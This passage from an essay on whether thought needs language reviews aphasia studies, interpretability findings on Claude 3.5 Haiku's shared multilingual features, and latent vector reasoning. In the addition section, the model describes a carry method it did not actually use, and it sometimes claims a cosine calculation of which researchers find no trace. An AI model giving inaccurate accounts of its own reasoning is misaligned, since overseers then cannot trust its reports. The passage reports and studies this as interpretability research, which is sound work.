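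Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas for language and reasoning together, so a person may lose both abilities even if neither depends on the other. This explains well why the two impairments often occur together, but it doesn't rule out that S.A. and G.S. still used inner words. Words without grammar would be a poor medium for complex reasoning, though, since the same words would stand for a diver splashing a dolphin and a dolphin splashing a diver. The patients are therefore stronger evidence against thinking in English sentences than against using words as labels.

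Another reply relies on experiments in which people do worse on a task while repeating words. This shows that the task needs language only if an equally hard activity without words interferes less than repeating words does, and many experiments lack this control. In addition, repeating syllables mainly uses brain areas for hearing and speaking rather than the language network.

Drawing on Chomsky's linguistics, Watumull argues in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts rather than merely expressing existing ones, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. This could be true of some conscious thoughts but not of the reasoning in these experiments. It is a theory of what language does, so it doesn't by itself explain how people with severe aphasia find abstract rules.

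Some evidence also suggests that the separation isn't complete. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network was active during a task that required people to combine meanings without using words, but that people could do the task without it. Activity in the network during a task is thus weak evidence that the task depends on language. Kean and colleagues add that language might contribute too briefly for fMRI to detect, and that words, digits or diagrams can help people store intermediate results.

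*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* argues that inner speech, or something close to it, is the only language of thought with good empirical support. This may be compatible with the brain scans, since people can have an inner voice that uses sentences and still do much of their logic in some other format. But it conflicts with treating the scans as support for a general-purpose Mentalese.

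### Concepts shared across languages in a model

Researchers can examine a language model's internal processing in more detail than a brain's, because they can record and change every number in it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They built a second network that approximately reproduces parts of the model's processing using 30 million "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas or smallness. They traced which features affected an answer, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

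In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness, and other features determined the language of the answer. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three.

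They could also change parts of the task separately:

| Change to the model's features | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace "opposite" with "synonym" | A synonym of "small", in the language of the question |
| Replace "small" with "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the question |
| Replace one language with another | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

To measure sharing more generally, they compared translations of whole paragraphs. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active in two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

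$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two language versions of a text each activate 60 features and share 40, the overlap is 40 out of 80 distinct features, or 50%. Overlap was highest in the model's middle layers, while layers near the input and output were more specific to each language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features between languages that a smaller model did, and suggests that Haiku has a kind of universal "language of thought".

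This is good evidence that some of the model's processing is independent of the language it reads and writes. However, the shared features are more directly connected to English words, so English is the model's default for output.

The experiment is also some evidence of combinatorial structure, since the researchers could replace one part without changing the others. The replacement was less clean than changing a word in a sentence, because they had to make the synonym features about six times as active as usual to get a synonym instead of an opposite.

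But reusable parts alone don't make a grammar. The same features could be active whether the dog chased the cat or the cat chased the dog. The experiment with opposites doesn't show how the model represents that difference, or that the model applies general rules to the form of its representations.

Another experiment shows why that is hard to establish. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became Sacramento. This shows that the model used an intermediate step, but not that it followed a rule that operates only on form. Such a rule would work whatever its symbols stood for, while finding a state's capital requires knowledge about that state.

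The method also has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to report. Their second network also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Attention may be especially important for tracking who did what to whom, so the method could miss some of the structure that matters most to the hypothesis.

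### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the model adds two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. For 36 + 59, it worked on two parts of the answer at once. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

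When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the features that produced 95 in this conversation were the same as before, with no sign of the school method.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's writing, but developed its own way of adding through training on the answers. Its explanation can therefore describe neat operations on symbols even if it got the answer partly by estimating.

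Only part of the model's real method is at odds with operations on form. It estimates the sum from the approximate sizes of the numbers, which is unlike applying a rule to symbols. But the other features respond to any two numbers ending in 6 and 9. They became active even in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. This part of the method works like a general rule, although the model may have memorised a table of single-digit sums.

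The explanation came after the answer, so the mismatch doesn't show that every chain of thought is misleading. In another example, the model wrote out the steps for finding the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. If a model writes a program and then its output, and nothing runs the program, there could likewise be no trace of the calculation inside the model.

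### Symbols and rules inside networks

*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) distinguishes representing structure from using representations that have that structure. The evidence about shared features is compatible with either. A library catalogue entry, for instance, can record that a book has twelve chapters without having chapters itself. The paper cites an argument that language models similarly represent the structure of sentences without using structured representations.

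It also cites evidence that the networks behind language models don't use variable binding, the temporary linking of a symbol such as $x$ to a particular thing. Binding lets the rule "if $x$ is a whale, $x$ is a mammal" apply to any animal. This evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it may not hold for newer models. The paper adds that even if a model has sentence-like representations, it counts as reasoning with them only if their structure causes one to lead to the next, as in the claim that thinking operates on form.

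A network can learn something close to such a rule. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network trained on a symbolic task that required several steps. Without writing a chain of thought, the network internally used backward chaining, a method that starts at the goal and finds each earlier step in turn. It could go back only a limited number of steps. This result is relevant to both combinatorial structure and operations on form. However, the network learned one artificial task that rewards this method, so the result shows that networks can work this way, not that general language models usually do.

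Other work in the same survey suggests a less sentence-like process. When a question requires an intermediate answer, a model may keep several possible intermediate answers active at once. For the question about Dallas, several states could be active to different degrees. An ordinary sentence names one state at a time, so a language of thought would need some way to express these degrees, such as the probabilities in the probabilistic version.

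### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some models can reason for several steps without writing anything. In latent reasoning, the model's internal state, a vector, goes directly back into its input in place of a chosen token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the process as

$$h_t=F_\theta\big(E(x),\,e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}},\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the question in vector form, $F_\theta$ is the network, and $h_t$ is its internal state at the last position. The function $g$ produces the next input, $e_{t+1}$, by either passing this state on unchanged or adjusting it. After a fixed number of steps, the model resumes writing text and gives its answer.

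Models usually learn to reason in vectors from written reasoning. As *Thinking Without Words* (2026) explains, the Coconut method gradually replaces parts of a written chain of thought with vectors. Another method, CODI, trains a model's internal reasoning to match its written reasoning. A vector can hold more information than a single token, so a model may need fewer steps when it reasons this way.

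If a model reasons in these vectors, its reasoning doesn't have to be in English, Python or any other written language, which would support the view that thought is independent of spoken language. But *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that changing Coconut's vectors had little effect on the model's later reasoning. The researchers conclude that the vectors act mostly as placeholders, and that the model relies on its ordinary processing and on shortcuts in the training data. So a model can produce these vectors and then answer correctly without having used them to reason.

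*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) found signs of progress in a different latent reasoning model. The researchers gave it arithmetic problems with one-digit answers and used the model's own decoder to list the five most likely tokens for each vector. The correct digit moved up this list from step to step in examples the model got right, but moved up and down without settling in examples it got wrong. This suggests the vectors can carry useful information, but gradually approaching an answer isn't the same as applying a sequence of rules to symbols.

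Continuous vectors don't rule out a language of thought either. The table of numbers for "John loves the girl" showed how a vector can contain structure that a simple operation recovers. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* uses the term "nonclassical language of thought" for the view that an inner language could work this way, without discrete symbols. The question for a latent reasoning model is whether its vectors contain such structure and whether later steps depend on it.

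It is difficult to learn the format of a model's thought by asking the model. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images using vectors, then translates those vectors into text. People can't write example vectors for the model to learn from, because nobody knows what a correct one looks like. The translation could also give a plausible but false account of the reasoning, as the explanation of 36 + 59 did.

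*Thinking Without Words* proposes a chain of thought made of abstract tokens instead of ordinary words, and suggests that these tokens can make reasoning as efficient as vectors do. A model that reasoned this way would be independent of English but would still use discrete symbols, as Fodor's theory requires.

For the same reason, if a model reasons better in its own code, that isn't necessarily evidence against a language of thought. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems invent an efficient private language and perform worse when they have to use one that people can understand. It presents this as a challenge to the language-of-thought hypothesis. But Fodor never claimed that Mentalese was a human language, and the private language could have a grammar of its own. The systems might also do worse because they had less practice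 with the human-readable language.

### Code and words on the same problem

No one seems to have compared a model's internal processing when it solves the same problem in code and in words. Ivanova and colleagues made this comparison in people, but the closest evidence from models is less direct. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's features for addition contribute to many kinds of text, including tables of costs, lists of references, and a line of Python that checks the value of (4 + 5) × 3. The model may therefore use some of the same features for arithmetic in code and in words, but the problems were different, and the model answered them without a chain of thought.

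Researchers often train a separate program, called a probe, to recover information from a model's internal state. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of models' internal states during code reasoning, explains that a probe may find the answer even when the rest of the model can't use it. So if a probe found the same intermediate result during reasoning in Python and in English, that alone wouldn't show that the model had used it in both.
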